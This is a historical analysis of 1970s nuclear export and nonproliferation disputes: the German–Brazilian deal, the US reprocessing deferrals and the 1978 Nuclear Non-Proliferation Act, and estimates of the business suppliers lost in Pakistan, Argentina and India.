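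### How good were the German arguments?

West Germany dropped Iran and kept Brazil because it had signed with Brazil. That choice is hard to reconcile with West Germany's main legal argument, which relied on Article IV of the NPT. One Social Democratic member of parliament said that joining the treaty would have made no sense if it did not allow the Brazilian sale, and American officials accepted that the treaty permitted the export. But Iran was a party to the NPT and Brazil was not, so treaty rights should have favored Iran.

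Schmidt also claimed that Brazil had accepted greater duties than the NPT would have imposed. The three-way agreement did go further on know-how, since it covered copies of German plants. But it was weaker on the most important point, because the NPT would have required safeguards on all of Brazil's nuclear activities.

One argument for keeping the deal was that West Germany had already signed it, which Genscher summed up as *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept." A supplier that breaks its word may lose other customers, as the United States had just learned with its fuel contracts. But West Germany had signed three months after the United States asked it to wait, so it knew of the objections when it made the commitment. France later showed that a government could withdraw from a signed contract and keep selling to the same buyer.

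West Germany had a serious economic reason to keep the deal. Kraftwerk Union expected it to secure 13,000 jobs in its own offices and factories, and some 300 German firms would get contracts. Bandarra gives a forecast of more than 100,000 new jobs over 15 years, but it comes from a letter by a nuclear industry society, which had reason to estimate high. Schmidt showed Vance figures on the jobs at risk and said they were "extraordinarily important" to him personally.

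Almost all of these jobs depended on the reactors, which Washington did not oppose. The CIA judged that West Germany's loss from not selling the sensitive plants would be "marginal" if Brazil agreed to give them up and kept its other orders. If Bonn withdrew the plants on its own, the CIA expected Brazil to face strong domestic pressure to cancel everything, and other suppliers to be eager to replace the Germans. Bonn would therefore have most liked the Americans to persuade Brazil to back down, without Germany visibly taking part. France had likewise wanted South Korea and Pakistan to be the ones to back down.

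German officials suspected that American companies would be among those replacements. Bechtel's offer gave them some reason to think so, and American fuel guarantees would have taken business from Urenco. But the State Department had blocked Bechtel, which it would probably not have done if its only aim was to win the order. By April 1977 the CIA reported that Schmidt and most of his officials accepted the American concern as genuine. Schmidt still told Italy's prime minister that parts of American industry and the labor unions had "tangible motives of competition".

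Finally, the Germans argued that a ban would discriminate against developing countries, and Genscher spoke of "technological colonialism". Christopher did not deny the discrimination, but said that the United States would accept it if doing so prevented a nuclear catastrophe.

### Dissent in the German foreign office

Some German diplomats raised the same objections to the deal as the Americans, and raised them earlier. Hellmuth Roth, the foreign office's disarmament specialist, warned in February 1975 that the safeguards were inadequate. In a sharper memorandum before the signing, he called it a "self-delusion" to think that the contract served nonproliferation. He asked whether the government wanted a policy in words only or considered the spread of nuclear weapons "an existential question".

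Roth insisted that Genscher see this second memorandum. Genscher wrote on it that there should be consultations, but none took place, and in November the ministry filed the memorandum as "no longer urgent". Hermes had risen through the trade section, which strongly supported the sale, and it was his recommendation that had gone to the cabinet. The quarrel resembled the one in France, except that Giscard distrusted the exporters and Schmidt shared their enthusiasm.

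Even Genscher was more flexible than Hermes, his chief negotiator. In January 1977 Genscher wanted to explore Carter's idea of guaranteed fuel for Brazil, but Hermes rejected it. After the February talks, von Staden wrote to Genscher urging three-way consultations with Brazil, which Hermes had also turned down. After reading the letter, Hermes remarked that a more sensitive man would have good reason to be angry.

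### The Dutch, the British and the French

The Dutch had leverage over the deal because they had a veto in Urenco. Brazil needed Urenco's enriched uranium to run its German reactors until the jet-nozzle plant was ready. Urenco's three partners agreed in October 1976 to supply the uranium, but two months later the Dutch government demanded stricter conditions because it feared that Brazil could use plutonium from the reprocessing plant to make a crude bomb. Bandarra adds that the Dutch worried about American retaliation against the enrichment plant they planned to build at Almelo.

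The agreed solution was controlled storage for the plutonium. The IAEA had the authority to arrange this but no system in place, and Brazil disliked the idea of a foreign-controlled site on its territory. A compromise in late 1977 nearly collapsed when a new Dutch government questioned it. Schmidt warned that Brazil might turn to the United States or France after its commitment to Urenco expired in March 1978. Under the final settlement in 1978, Brazil would store the plutonium under West German supervision, and the Dutch and British could visit on request.

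Dutch resistance brought tighter controls but did not stop the sale. It also led Schmidt to conclude that West Germany needed its own enrichment plant. He said he would not let the Dutch parliament reduce West Germany to "a third-rate country".

Britain objected more quietly. It made a "fairly strong" protest in April 1975, but its foreign office avoided public criticism for fear of losing German help on other matters. By July 1978 the foreign secretary, David Owen, had lost patience. He told Genscher that selling reprocessing technology to Brazil was wrong. He suggested that West Germany reconsider now that France was withdrawing from its deal with Pakistan, but Genscher declined.

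Schmidt had hoped for French support. As late as February 1977, he and President Giscard d'Estaing discussed how to resist Carter together, but that month the French told West Germany that they would give up the Pakistani contract if Carter could persuade Pakistan. At the London summit in May, Giscard warned Schmidt that France did not want to become an accomplice if any of the reprocessing technology going to Brazil was originally French. Schmidt assured him that it was not. In late 1978 Giscard claimed to have evidence that Brazil wanted a bomb, but Schmidt still did not withdraw from the deal.

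France could afford stricter export rules because it could sell reprocessing services instead of plants, and its reactor builders had a profitable home market. West Germany had neither advantage. Giscard and Schmidt acknowledged this difference in February 1977, but a month later a French diplomat told the Germans that commercial considerations must always "take a backseat".

### What was left of the deal

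Brazil's financial problems shrank the contract more than foreign pressure did. By early 1977 inflation was 45 percent a year and the economy was slowing. Some Brazilians had doubted the program from the start. Scientists asked why a country with so much unused hydroelectric power needed it, and the minister of mines and energy privately told an American official in 1975 that the agreement was "not so great".

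Hilfrich writes that Brazil cut the program heavily and that it had effectively stopped by the end of the 1970s, while Bandarra dates the slowdown to the 1980s. The program did not give Brazil a complete fuel cycle, and in 1978 the Brazilian government began a secret program of its own. The Wilson Center puts more of the blame for the delays on foreign restrictions. These certainly affected the fuel technology, but they explain the reactor delays less convincingly, because Washington had never asked West Germany to withhold the reactors.

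Of the eight planned reactors, only Angra 2 was finished. It began operating in 2000, a quarter of a century after the signing.

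## What did the United States give up under Ford and Carter?

The United States gave up commercial reprocessing at home while pressing France and West Germany not to sell reprocessing plants abroad. President Ford delayed it in October 1976. President Carter deferred it indefinitely in April 1977 and slowed work on plutonium-fuelled reactors. A year later Congress passed export rules much stricter than the London guidelines. The domestic decisions probably cost fairly little, because reprocessing was already a poor business in America. The export rules put more at risk, because they changed the terms for customers who had already signed agreements.

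### Ford's deferral

In the summer of 1976 the government was still considering whether to promote reprocessing. Robert Seamans, the head of the Energy Research and Development Administration, had recommended a program to provide it in the United States. Brent Scowcroft and Jim Cannon, two of Ford's senior aides, urged him to have the idea developed.

Ford ordered a review of nuclear policy and announced a different conclusion on 28 October in his *Statement on Nuclear Policy* (Ford, 1976). He said that avoiding proliferation "must take precedence over economic interests" and that the country should no longer regard reprocessing as a "necessary and inevitable step" in using nuclear fuel. He told Seamans's agency to delay commercial reprocessing and to help utilities store their used fuel, so that no reactor would shut down for lack of space. He also asked all countries to stop exporting enrichment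 and reprocessing plants for at least three years.

The announcement came five days before the presidential election. David Rossin recalls in an essay for PBS that Carter had promised in September to stop the country's one large reprocessing project until it was needed and safe, and then to allow it only under multinational control. *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy* (Martinez 2002) argues that Carter also had political reasons to oppose reprocessing, since doing so won him credibility with environmentalists while still letting him assure the industry that he accepted nuclear reactors.

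Ford's advisers thought he was giving up little. In a memo to the president, they called reprocessing "useful but not crucial" to nuclear power for the next 10 to 20 years. They also warned that opponents of nuclear power were exploiting the uncertainty about reprocessing and waste, and that six more states would vote on anti-nuclear measures in November. A clear policy on plutonium might therefore help the reactor business.

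Ford left one plutonium program alone, saying that his decisions did not affect research on breeder reactors. A breeder turns uranium-238 into more plutonium than it burns, so it can draw energy from the 99 percent of natural uranium that ordinary reactors mostly waste. But its fuel has to be reprocessed to get the plutonium out. The research was planned on the assumption that nobody would decide on commercial use before 1986.

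### Barnwell and Clinch River

Carter went further on 7 April 1977. In *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review* (Carter, 1977), he deferred commercial reprocessing without setting a date to reconsider it, postponed the commercial use of breeder reactors, and moved research money to fuel cycles that would not give direct access to bomb material. He kept the existing embargo on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

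The most visible loss was the Barnwell reprocessing plant in South Carolina. American companies had tried commercial reprocessing twice before. The owners of a plant at West Valley, New York, gave up when regulators demanded expensive protection against earthquakes, and General Electric abandoned a smaller plant in Illinois without operating it. Barnwell's private owners, Allied-General Nuclear Services, had spent roughly $250 million by 1977. They still needed facilities to turn liquid plutonium into a solid and to treat the waste, and they wanted federal help to build them.

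Carter said Barnwell would get "neither Federal encouragement nor funding". That December the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and nuclear exports, ended the proceedings that might have let American utilities use plutonium fuel, which left Barnwell with no domestic market for its plutonium. The owners kept the site open with research contracts until they closed it in 1983. They sued the government for compensation and lost, so private investors bore most of the cost.

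The government also took on a new obligation. In 1977 the Department of Energy announced that it would take over used fuel that utilities had expected to send for reprocessing, according to *An Evaluation of Federal Support of the Barnwell Reprocessing Plant* (1978), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

Carter had less success in stopping the Clinch River breeder, a demonstration reactor planned for Tennessee. In November 1977 he vetoed an energy bill that authorized money for it. By then the project's estimated cost had risen from about $700 million to more than $2 billion. Congress kept paying for design work and components, and cancelled the project only in October 1983, after the government and its partners had spent more than $1.5 billion. That sum is a poor measure of what nonproliferation cost, because Carter had wanted to stop the spending sooner and Congress ended the project largely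 because of its price.

### The case for starting at home

Ford argued that domestic policy on reprocessing had to be compatible with what the United States asked of other countries. Washington had just pushed South Korea to cancel a small plant and was objecting to larger ones for Pakistan and Brazil. It could hardly tell these governments that plutonium was too dangerous to separate while it helped finish the Barnwell reprocessing plant, which was larger than any of the plants it opposed.

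Stopping reprocessing at home also supported Carter's claim that American experience had shown a country could run reactors well without it. If the largest nuclear power program in the world could do without separated plutonium, a buyer with one or two reactors would find it harder to explain why it needed any.

Ford admitted that the United States, which by his estimate now supplied less than half of reactor exports, could not control the spread of reprocessing alone. It had to persuade other suppliers, and PBS's Rossin describes Carter's deferral as an example for other countries to follow. Carter did not mention setting an example in his written statement. According to Papers Past's *America moves to limit nuclear fuel*, an April 1977 newspaper report, he said he did not want to stop countries such as France and Germany from using the reprocessing plants they already had. He only wanted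 them not to sell such plants.

That exception weakened the argument, because Carter had removed one double standard, between the United States and everyone else, but accepted another, between countries that already reprocessed and countries that did not. Japan did not fit clearly into either group, since its first reprocessing plant was about to open. According to Hilfrich, Michael Armacost of the National Security Council staff warned that stopping Japan after tacitly accepting the German sale to Brazil would "smack of gross discrimination against a close ally".

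### The conditions in the 1978 act

Carter sent Congress a nonproliferation bill a few weeks after his April statement and signed the final version on 10 March 1978. U.S. Congress' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* (1978) set six criteria for exports of nuclear material, reactors and sensitive technology:

1. IAEA safeguards must cover the exported material and facilities, and any plutonium made with them.
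2. The buyer must not use them for a nuclear explosive, or for research on one.
3. The buyer must protect them physically.
4. The buyer must not pass them to another country without American approval.
5. The buyer must not reprocess the fuel without American approval.
6. The same conditions must apply to anything the buyer builds with exported sensitive technology.

Much of this matched the London guidelines, but the fifth criterion went well beyond them, since the guidelines only asked suppliers to seek a say over reprocessing. The United States already had a veto over reprocessing in some agreements, and had claimed one in South Korea. Iran had rejected an American veto in 1975 (Cleary 2012, *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*), and the two governments never signed an agreement.

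The act also required the secretaries of energy and state to conclude, before a new plant could be approved to reprocess, that this would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They had to give the most weight to "timely warning", meaning that the United States would learn of a diversion well before the country could turn the material into a bomb. This test is hard to meet for a plant that produces separated plutonium, which needs little further work to become a bomb. Approval was easier for plants that had already handled power-reactor fuel, such as those in France and Britain, because officials only had to "attempt to ensure" comparable conditions.

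The act made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply to states without nuclear weapons, a condition the London group had failed to adopt. Buyers had some time to change their minds. The condition applied to export applications filed from September 1979, more than 18 months after the act became law, and to earlier applications if the first shipment would come in March 1980 or later, at least two years after it became law.

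### Old agreements, cut-offs and waivers

Congress told the president to start renegotiating existing cooperation agreements immediately. New agreements had to contain nine guarantees, including safeguards that would outlast the agreement and an American right to take back material and equipment if the buyer exploded a nuclear device or ended IAEA inspections. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (1978)*, an encyclopedia entry, describes years of "painstaking country-by-country negotiation" that followed.

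The old agreements formally stayed in force, but the NRC could not issue an export licence unless the buyer met the new criteria, so a customer that refused could receive no fuel. Congress allowed some delay on the two most disputed criteria, which required American approval for resale and for reprocessing. A country or group of countries had 30 days to agree to talks, then 23 months to conduct them. The president could extend the delay a year at a time for a "group of nations", which in practice meant the European Community.

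Another section listed conduct that would end all American nuclear exports to a country. The United States would cut off a state without nuclear weapons if it exploded a nuclear device, ended or seriously violated IAEA safeguards, or did work that directly helped it make a bomb and failed to move toward stopping. It would also cut off any country, including an ally, that helped a non-weapon state with such work. The same rule covered any country that agreed to transfer reprocessing equipment or technology to a non-weapon state's control, except under internationally agreed arrangements.

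These penalties applied only to what countries did after the act took effect. India's 1974 test did not trigger them, nor did Germany's contract with Brazil or France's with Pakistan. Congress thus exempted contracts that other suppliers had already signed, but not the existing agreements between the United States and its own customers.

The president could waive most of these requirements. For example, if the NRC refused a licence, he could approve the export by executive order if refusing would be "seriously prejudicial" to American nonproliferation aims or would endanger national security. Refusing a buyer that had failed a nonproliferation test could still harm those aims, because a customer that lost its American fuel might end the inspections that came with it or buy from a supplier that asked for less. After the president approved an export, Congress had 60 days in session to block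 it by a vote of both houses. Similar procedures applied to full-scope safeguards and cut-offs.

The act also contained promises. It directed the government to expand enrichment capacity and to propose an international fuel authority. It also called for an interim stockpile of reactor fuel that could produce up to 100,000 megawatt-years of electricity, the output of a hundred 1,000-megawatt reactors running for a year. The president was to try to limit the authority's benefits to states that accepted full-scope safeguards and built no new enrichment or reprocessing plants. The authority was never created, so buyers had to meet the new conditions without receiving the main benefit the act had promised.

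### The allied reply

Allied governments objected that America was giving up something it did not need. Carter largely agreed. He told reporters that the United States was "blessed" with moderate amounts of uranium and large amounts of coal, and would not need commercial breeders for 20 years, though he could not speak for other countries (Carter 1977, *European Newspaper Journalists*). He also pointed out that America was not destroying its used fuel, so it could still extract the plutonium later.

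Western Europe and Japan had much less uranium than the United States and had suffered more from the oil crisis. Giscard told the other leaders at the London summit in May 1977 that "the point of departure is energy needs, not the Non-Proliferation Treaty." A breeder program could help a country that imported its uranium get much more energy from each shipment and depend less on suppliers, including the United States. Japan's prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, argued that American worries about proliferation should not hinder cooperation with Japan, according to Papers Past's *Japanese may ask U.S. for stable uranium flow*.

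GAO's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing and the Problems of Safeguarding* (1980) gives the objection some support. It records that the U.S. government justified the deferral partly by saying that the country's nuclear program could continue for the foreseeable future without reprocessing. This was a good reason for the United States to defer reprocessing, but it gave a country with different resources little reason to do the same.

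The Americans could have made their example more attractive by taking other countries' used fuel. Carter rejected this as impractical at the London summit, and Schmidt told Fukuda afterwards that the United States did not want to offer a full set of fuel services after all. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, recognized that accepting used fuel would be a "key incentive", but the United States never carried out the plans.

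The 1978 act caused a sharper quarrel. Schmidt called it an "unfriendly act" and a "breach of law" because it threatened to cut off supplies unless partners renegotiated treaties still in force. The American agreement with Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy organization, gave the United States no veto over reprocessing inside the Community. The Europeans now had to discuss granting one or risk losing their fuel.

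Ford had warned against this in his October 1976 statement. He said that foreign customers feared "arbitrary new controls imposed well after a long-term agreement", and that reliable agreements were essential for reactors and fuel. Congress answered that a supplier should not be bound forever to conditions that India had shown to be too weak. Both concerns were reasonable, but a customer whose fuel contracts had become conditional in 1974 had good reason to see the second change as part of a pattern.

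### The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation

Carter had also proposed a joint study of the technical questions, partly to ease the dispute. The study, called the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), began in Washington in October 1977 with 40 countries and grew to 66. It held 134 working-group meetings before it finished in February 1980, according to *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation* by Skjoldebrand, who coordinated the IAEA's technical work for the study.

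The participants agreed at the start that this would be a technical study, not a negotiation, and that its results would not bind any of them. Eight working groups covered subjects from uranium supply to waste, each led by countries that had volunteered. Japan and Britain led the group on reprocessing, and Belgium, Italy and the Soviet Union led the one on breeder reactors. The United States led the group on alternative fuel cycles with South Korea and Romania. An American law professor, Abram Chayes, chaired the committee that coordinated all eight groups.

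This design made an endorsement of Carter's policy unlikely. Countries that had invested in plutonium led the two groups that mattered most to the dispute, and the reports had to reflect a consensus. The final reports contained no dissenting views and no policy recommendations. The closing conference declared that effective measures could reduce the danger of proliferation "without jeopardizing energy supplies", a statement both sides could accept.

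In November 1979, American officials listed the gains and losses from the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (NonPro Archive, *INFCE Status Report*, 1979). They counted some of its findings as gains. The evaluation found little economic advantage in recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors, and it played down developing countries' need for reprocessing and breeders. It also found that countries could safely dispose of used fuel without reprocessing it, and it supported using less highly enriched uranium in research reactors. These findings undermined the commercial excuse for reprocessing plants like the one Pakistan had ordered.

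The losses mostly concerned breeders and the industrial countries. In the American view, the study grossly exaggerated the growth of nuclear power and seriously underestimated how much uranium would be available. Together, these errors made breeders look necessary, because many reactors would be competing for scarce uranium. The study also came "close to saying all fuel cycles are equal" in their proliferation risk, and treated safeguards and vague institutional measures as an adequate answer to that risk.

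The Americans were right that the forecasts were too high. Nuclear orders collapsed and uranium remained plentiful, so breeders were no longer urgent. But the Americans' own forecasts had also been too high. In 1976 Ford expected the United States to have 145 to 160 nuclear plants by 1985, and it had fewer than 100.

Washington did not change its position on plutonium after the study. The American representative, Gerard Smith, told the final conference that the United States did not necessarily agree with every statement in the reports. A draft reply in the NRC's files quotes him as saying that the country could still "prudently defer" moves toward a plutonium economy.

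### Carter's waivers and Reagan's reversal

Carter enforced the act less strictly than its text suggested, and Hilfrich describes his handling of it as lenient and pragmatic. Before the act passed, he allowed Japan to open its reprocessing plant at Tokai under a temporary agreement. In February 1980, when the European Community had still not accepted an American veto, he extended its exemption. Later presidents renewed the exemption every year until the two sides reached a new agreement in the 1990s. Carter also approved fuel for India's Tarapur reactors in 1980 over the NRC's objections.

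By then Carter's officials no longer tried to discourage reprocessing everywhere. In a strategy memo for 1980, the State Department told him that European and Japanese reprocessing of American-supplied fuel, and the use of the resulting plutonium, were among the most critical issues. The proposed strategy required no change in the law. The act's waivers were broad enough for the government to compromise with allies while keeping the stricter terms for other countries.

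President Reagan promised not to obstruct reprocessing and breeder reactors in countries with advanced nuclear programs where he saw no proliferation risk. He then lifted the deferral of commercial reprocessing in October 1981, but the 1978 act remained law.

No American company took up the offer. In *Tribute to Jimmy Carter*, Clements (2024) blames financial and technical obstacles. Clements runs a group that campaigns against plutonium use, but Barnwell's closure supports the financial explanation, since it came two years after the government stopped opposing the plant in 1981. Investors may also have feared that a later president would reverse the policy again. French and British companies did find foreign customers for reprocessing in these years, often utilities whose governments wanted plutonium for breeders or a place to send used fuel. American utilities had less need for reprocessing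 because they had cheap uranium and, from 1982, a federal promise to take their waste.

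## How much business was lost, and did rivals take it?

The suppliers lost much less than the prices of the disputed contracts suggest. Rivals did take some orders from stricter sellers, most clearly in Argentina, where a German firm beat a cheaper Canadian offer. But American reactor exports fell mainly because foreign competitors had caught up and demand had collapsed.

### What a forgone sale costs

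A supplier that gives up a sale loses the price but also avoids the expense of building the plant. A simple formula for the cost is therefore:

cost = (V × m × p) − G + R

V is the contract value, m is the profit margin, and p is the chance that the sale would otherwise have gone ahead. G is the profit on any business the supplier gains instead. R is the profit it later loses because other customers trust it less. Any compensation for a cancelled contract is additional.

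The formula works best for a busy firm, which can put its workers on another job. In a slump, the lost wages matter too. Lafleur's 1980 briefing for American nuclear regulators, *Commission Visit of Mr. Reinhard Ueberhorst, FRG*, reported that Kraftwerk Union was using only 55 percent of its capacity and had received no domestic orders since 1975. An export order was therefore worth considerably more to the firm than the profit on it.

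### The Pakistani plant

France's withdrawal from its Pakistani contract is the easiest case to estimate because France eventually paid a known sum in compensation, though the other inputs to the estimate are guesses.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Contract value (V) | $150 million in 1978 | Assumed |
| Profit margin (m) | 10 percent | Assumed |
| Chance of completion (p) | 70 percent | Assumed |
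| Profit on business gained (G) | Zero | Assumed |
| Damage to reputation (R) | Zero | Assumed |
| Compensation | 650 million francs in credits in 1992, about $120 million | Documented |

The expected profit was $150 million × 0.10 × 0.70 = $10.5 million, or about $50 million in 2024 dollars. The compensation was worth about $270 million in 2024 dollars, which brings the total to $320 million. Doubling both the assumed price and margin raises the total to about $470 million.

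Most of the cost therefore came from cancelling after signing. If France had refused Pakistan before then, it would have lost the profit but would probably have owed nothing.

Setting G at zero may overstate the cost. France sold Pakistan minesweepers for 1,300 million francs around the time of the settlement, and a 10 percent profit on them would be about $54 million in 2024 dollars. But Pakistan might have bought the ships anyway.

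There is also little sign that France damaged its reputation as a supplier. South Korea, which had lost its own deal for a French reprocessing plant, ordered two French power reactors in November 1980. GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) describes that order as essentially fulfilling commitments from the mid-1970s. France therefore kept its reactor business in South Korea, which was much larger than the reprocessing deal it gave up.

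### The contracts in constant money

The known sums measure different things, so they cannot simply be added up. The table converts them to 2024 dollars using American consumer prices.

| Case | Sum at the time | In 2024 dollars | What the sum covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 1975 | $5 billion | $29 billion | The whole German package, which went ahead |
| Argentina, 1979 | $1 billion | $4.3 billion | Canada's losing offer |
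| Barnwell, by 1977 | $250 million | $1.3 billion | Private spending on the American reprocessing plant |
| Pakistan, 1992 | $120 million | $270 million | French compensation |
| Argentina, about 1979 | $60 million | $260 million | A lost American order for reactor components |
| South Korea, 1975 | $4 million | $23 million | The French firm's spending before cancellation |

If Canada's offer was in Canadian dollars, it was worth about 15 percent less. The Brazilian figure is also uncertain. Lafleur put the package at about $10 billion in 1980, and the dollar's fall against the mark explains only part of the difference.

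West Germany never gave up the Brazilian contract, by far the largest of these deals. Spread over the program's 15 years, it came to about 800 million marks a year. West Germany exported goods worth about 220 billion marks in 1975, so the contract would have added less than 0.4 percent to annual exports, but the German nuclear industry badly needed it.

In the other countries, too, the national government could afford the losses more easily than the firms could. The estimated French loss in Pakistan was less than a tenth of a percent of one year's French exports. Canada's offer to Argentina was worth about 2 percent of a year's Canadian exports, but the Canadian nuclear industry was desperate for the sale. A study for the industry's association found that the industry needed to sell two reactors a year to survive.

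### What American firms lost

Congress asked GAO to report on the effects of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 after three years. GAO tried to count the orders American firms had lost because of the act, but concluded that it could not quantify them. Averaging its yearly figures for reactor exports in the non-communist world over each period still gives a rough test.

| Period | All reactor exports, megawatts a year | American exports, megawatts a year | American share |
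|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–73 | 6,200 | 5,400 | 86 percent |
| 1974–77 | 8,600 | 3,900 | 45 percent |
| 1978–80 | 3,300 | 1,300 | 39 percent |

American firms lost most of their market share before the act passed. Afterward, their annual exports fell by about 2,600 megawatts. Exports would still have fallen by about 2,400 megawatts if the firms had kept their 45 percent share of the shrunken market, so falling demand explains about nine-tenths of the later decline. The rest is about 600 megawatts over three years, the capacity of one small reactor.

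This estimate is fragile because buyers worldwide placed only 12 orders in those three years, and a single large one would change the result. It also leaves out the effect of earlier American policy, some of which Congress later wrote into the act.

GAO looked at the earlier orders country by country. Spain bought two German reactors because the financing was better. General Electric lost a South African order after its partnership with a European firm broke up. But American policy did contribute to the losses in Brazil and Iran. Iran ordered six reactors from West Germany and France instead. By 1981 Iran's new government intended to end the nuclear program, so West Germany and France were unlikely to get the business they had expected from those orders.

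The best example of a sale lost because of the act was smaller. The American firm Combustion Engineering was apparently a leading candidate to supply a reactor vessel and other parts for an Argentine plant. Argentina had not accepted full-scope safeguards, which the act required for exports. While the two governments looked for a way around this, the order went to a German firm. Industry officials valued it at $60 million and 200 jobs for three years.

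The Commerce Department argued that GAO's approach could miss part of the damage, because every added obstacle makes a sale less likely even if no single obstacle decides it. This objection is reasonable, since an auditor who looks for the main cause of each lost order will overlook a small cause that affects many of them. An earlier GAO report on the same question, *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980), had called differences in nonproliferation policy "but one of the many factors" in a buyer's choice.

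Buyers also protected themselves without leaving American suppliers. South Korea ordered four Westinghouse reactors after the act passed, but insisted on the right to cancel if American export licences came late. Two of these reactors, ordered in 1979, accounted for about $1.4 billion in exports. In 1980 Taiwan, which had bought all six of its reactors from American firms, invited international bids for the first time. It required each bidder's government to promise export licences and 40 years of enrichment services.

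Some foreign customers cancelled American enrichment contracts, citing security of supply. The US government provided the enrichment, so it lost this revenue directly. But customers had wanted a second supplier since the early 1970s, and a worldwide surplus of enrichment capacity had made it easy to leave. The act gave them another reason to do so.

### Canada's stricter policy

Canada tightened its export terms before its rivals did, and had more trouble with customers as a result. In December 1974 it began requiring a binding promise not to make nuclear explosives, including "peaceful" ones. It also demanded the right to approve resale, reprocessing and enrichment above 20 percent. It asked existing customers, including Argentina, to accept tougher terms. In December 1976 it restricted new nuclear trade to NPT members and, in practice, to other countries that accepted full-scope safeguards.

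India was the first customer Canada lost. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) was helping it build a second power reactor in Rajasthan. Canadian staff stopped work, and two years of negotiations failed. India finished the reactor by itself in 1981, according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *Past CANDU Sales* (1996), a history by a group that campaigns against nuclear power. By 1996 India was also running six more reactors of its own based on the Canadian design.

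AECL could have expected to supply only a shrinking share of those six reactors. It had given India the design free of charge, and Indian firms had supplied 55 percent of the first Rajasthan reactor and 75 percent of the second. Canada probably missed out on selling India some parts and engineering services, but no rival supplier took over the building program.

Canada's other sales prospects were poor for many reasons. After 1975 AECL pursued customers from Britain to Indonesia, and by the end of 1978 it had sold one reactor, to Romania. GAO later counted four Romanian orders. But *The Collapse of the CANDU Market*, by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, reports that Romania had not ordered any components three years after the sale, and that Canada withdrew its credit in 1982. A study of AECL published by the Government of Canada (1987) has sections on its weak export marketing,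 neglect of heavy water and failure to sell in the American market.

A Canadian government review, leaked in 1981, blamed the trouble partly on safeguards, but also on financing, weak demand and fierce competition. It suggested that looser rules might open up markets in South Africa, the Middle East and Taiwan, but would do great political damage. Matching French and German credit might require subsidies of 25 to 30 percent of a reactor's price, the review estimated, so Canadian taxpayers could end up worse off if Canada won an order than if it lost one.

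### Argentina chooses the dearer offer

Argentina is the strongest case of undercutting. In April 1979 AECL offered it a second CANDU reactor, a research reactor, a heavy-water plant, a fuel factory and a licence to build more CANDUs for $1 billion. A German and Swiss group offered a similar package for $1.5 billion, although the 600-megawatt version of the German reactor had not yet been designed. That October, Argentina chose a reactor from Kraftwerk Union and a heavy-water plant from Switzerland.

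The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Australia* (1979) records that Gerard Smith, the American negotiator, told the Swiss at a meeting in Switzerland in November 1979 that Argentina was ready to pay half a billion dollars more to avoid the full-scope safeguards that Canada required. Tarnoff (1979), in *Memorandum From the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, wrote that Argentina had split its order among several suppliers partly to avoid these safeguards, and called this a "divide and conquer" strategy.

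Splitting the order helped Argentina because each seller could look only at its own part. The Swiss had safeguards on the heavy-water technology they were selling and said they could not ask for more than international law required. They also argued that if they demanded too much, Argentina could build a heavy-water plant by itself, without any inspections.

Avoiding inspections probably explains only part of the half-billion-dollar gap, because Argentina had other reasons to avoid Canada. Von Arx, one of the Swiss officials, told Smith that Argentina did not believe the low Canadian bid after seeing huge cost overruns on its first CANDU. That reactor, ordered in 1973, was also late, partly because of defective boilers. But AECL had absorbed much of the overrun itself, which weakens von Arx's explanation. By 1977, AECL expected to lose $130 million on its $150 million part of the contract.

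Disputes over human rights had also soured relations. In the summer of 1979 Canadian dockworkers refused to load heavy water for Argentina and demanded the release of 16 imprisoned trade unionists. In October Canada's external affairs minister, Flora MacDonald, denounced the Argentine government at the United Nations. Argentina announced its choice within days. AECL's chairman, Ross Campbell, blamed both the speech and his government's "waffling" on safeguards. Despite the timing, the speech was probably not decisive, since a government would hardly reject a billion-dollar package after only a few days' thought.

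Canada, the strictest seller, lost the order even though it had already softened its terms under competition. In 1979 it agreed to transfer heavy-water technology without requiring Argentina to postpone its reprocessing program. Brzezinski (1979), in *Memorandum from the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, called this a "serious defeat" for the American position.

It is less clear whether West Germany broke a promise. The Canadian campaign group writes that Bonn had agreed to require full-scope safeguards, then dropped the demand just before Argentina awarded the contract. According to Lafleur's briefing, people generally understood at the time of the award that West Germany would require inspections only at the new plant. A long delay over the export licence then suggested that Bonn wanted more, but by the spring of 1980 it had returned to its original position. In both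 accounts, Canada lost partly because its terms were stricter. Its embassy in Bonn complained publicly that safeguards had become "an element of the competition", which the London guidelines were supposed to prevent.

*The Text of the Agreement of 15 July 1981* (IAEA, 1981) provided for inspections of the exported plant, as the guidelines required. But the guidelines left a buyer free to look for a seller that did not insist on full-scope safeguards.

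Canada lost the order, but it may not have lost any profit. AECL had nearly wiped out its revenue on the first Argentine reactor, and its second offer was a third cheaper than its competitor's. The order was also worth less to West Germany than it seemed. Construction of the reactor, Atucha II, stopped for 13 years before it was finished, according to Power Magazine.

### Fuel for Tarapur

At Tarapur, near Bombay, a rival also replaced a stricter supplier, the United States, but the United States arranged the change itself. General Electric had built two reactors there, and the United States had agreed in 1963 to supply their enriched uranium until 1993. Deliveries became slow and irregular after 1975. The 1978 act then required full-scope safeguards, which India refused, arguing that a later law could not change the 1963 agreement.

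India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, explained the outcome to parliament in *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (Rajya Sabha, 1982). India had told the Americans that it would have to end the agreement unless they found a way to save it. In July 1982 Washington proposed that France supply the fuel instead. The rest of the agreement and its IAEA inspections would stay in force.

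The United States gave up the fuel sales and in return kept the inspections at Tarapur. The sales were small because the two reactors together produced about a third as much power as one large modern plant. India got fuel without accepting full-scope safeguards, so to that extent the American condition failed, as it would have if France had openly undercut the United States.

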